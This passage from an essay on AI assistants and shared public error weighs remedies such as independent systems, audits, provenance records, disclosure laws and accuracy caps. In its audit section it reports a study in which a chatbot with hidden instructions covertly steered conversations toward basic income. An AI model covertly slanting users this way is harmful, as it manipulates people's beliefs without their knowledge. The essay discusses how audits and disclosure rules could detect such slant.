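The fourth premise is therefore true in the sense that users of AI assistants share errors, and many do even when they use different assistants. Whether this leaves the public worse informed depends on how accurate the assistants are and how similar people's errors were before they used them.

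### Which remedies address which problem

| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent systems | Users make the same errors | Models from different companies fail on many of the same questions |
| Public audits | A widely used system has an undetected error or slant | Auditors find only what they ask about |
| Provenance records | AI output returns as apparent new evidence | Labels disappear when people restate a claim |
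| Legal duties | The system's owner slants it deliberately | "Slant" is hard to define |
| Limits on AI accuracy | People stop adding to general knowledge | Users get worse advice now |

Consulting several AI systems helps only to the extent that they fail on different questions. Chen found that combining models rarely beats using the best single one unless there is a good way to tell which model is right on a given question. To make assistants more independent, developers would need to give them different evidence, for example by having one work from journal articles and another from regulators' records. This would help much more than offering a similar model under a second brand name.

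People who consult several AI systems also have to make sense of several answers. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports an experiment in which people made predictions, for example about someone's income, and then saw advice from several AI systems. Advice from three systems usually made people more accurate, whether or not the systems agreed. When five systems split nearly evenly, their advice did not significantly improve accuracy.

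A public audit can help more people when they all use the same assistant. If 50,000 people ask one assistant about the heartburn drug, a single expert who checks the answer and gets it corrected can help all of them. If they asked 500 pharmacists instead, 100 people to each, an auditor would have to check all 500. Audits of slant should ask about contested subjects directly. Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, or 80 in all, and the covert chatbot brought up basic income in only two or three. An auditor who read a few dozen ordinary conversations could easily miss the slant, but one who asked about basic income would probably see it at once. Auditors would need to repeat the test often, because a company can change its chatbot's instructions overnight.

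Provenance records show where text came from and whether AI produced it, and Marchal and colleagues propose technical systems to provide them. Developers could use these records to leave AI-written text out of training data, and assistants could use them to count ten copies of a press release as one source. The records would also keep the assistant from treating the blog in the earlier example as independent confirmation, if the blogger had copied the text with its label. But they would not stop the loop that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, in which people absorb an AI's answer and then express it in their own words. Marchal and colleagues also propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience, which could preserve some independent sources of belief.

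The law could require companies to publish their chatbots' standing instructions, report changes to those instructions, and give outside researchers access for testing. These duties would target deliberate slant more directly than ordinary errors, which companies already have some reason to fix. A rule against covert persuasion would be fairly easy to state, but a rule requiring balanced answers would be harder because somebody has to decide what balance means on each subject, and a government with that power could impose its own slant. Disclosure rules avoid most of this problem, but they wouldn't reveal a slant that comes from training data and appears in no written instruction.

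The knowledge-collapse model points to a more drastic policy. According to a summary from the MIT Stone Center, a temporary moratorium on AI agents would let general knowledge recover, and a permanent cap would then limit the accuracy of their advice. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible. The policy would also deliberately give a patient worse advice today to prevent a loss that depends on an elasticity nobody has measured. The same model supports a much milder policy, because wider sharing of human knowledge always helps in the model. Governments and AI companies could, for example, pay people to publish solutions to new problems. This would reward them for helping others, a benefit that people in the model ignore.
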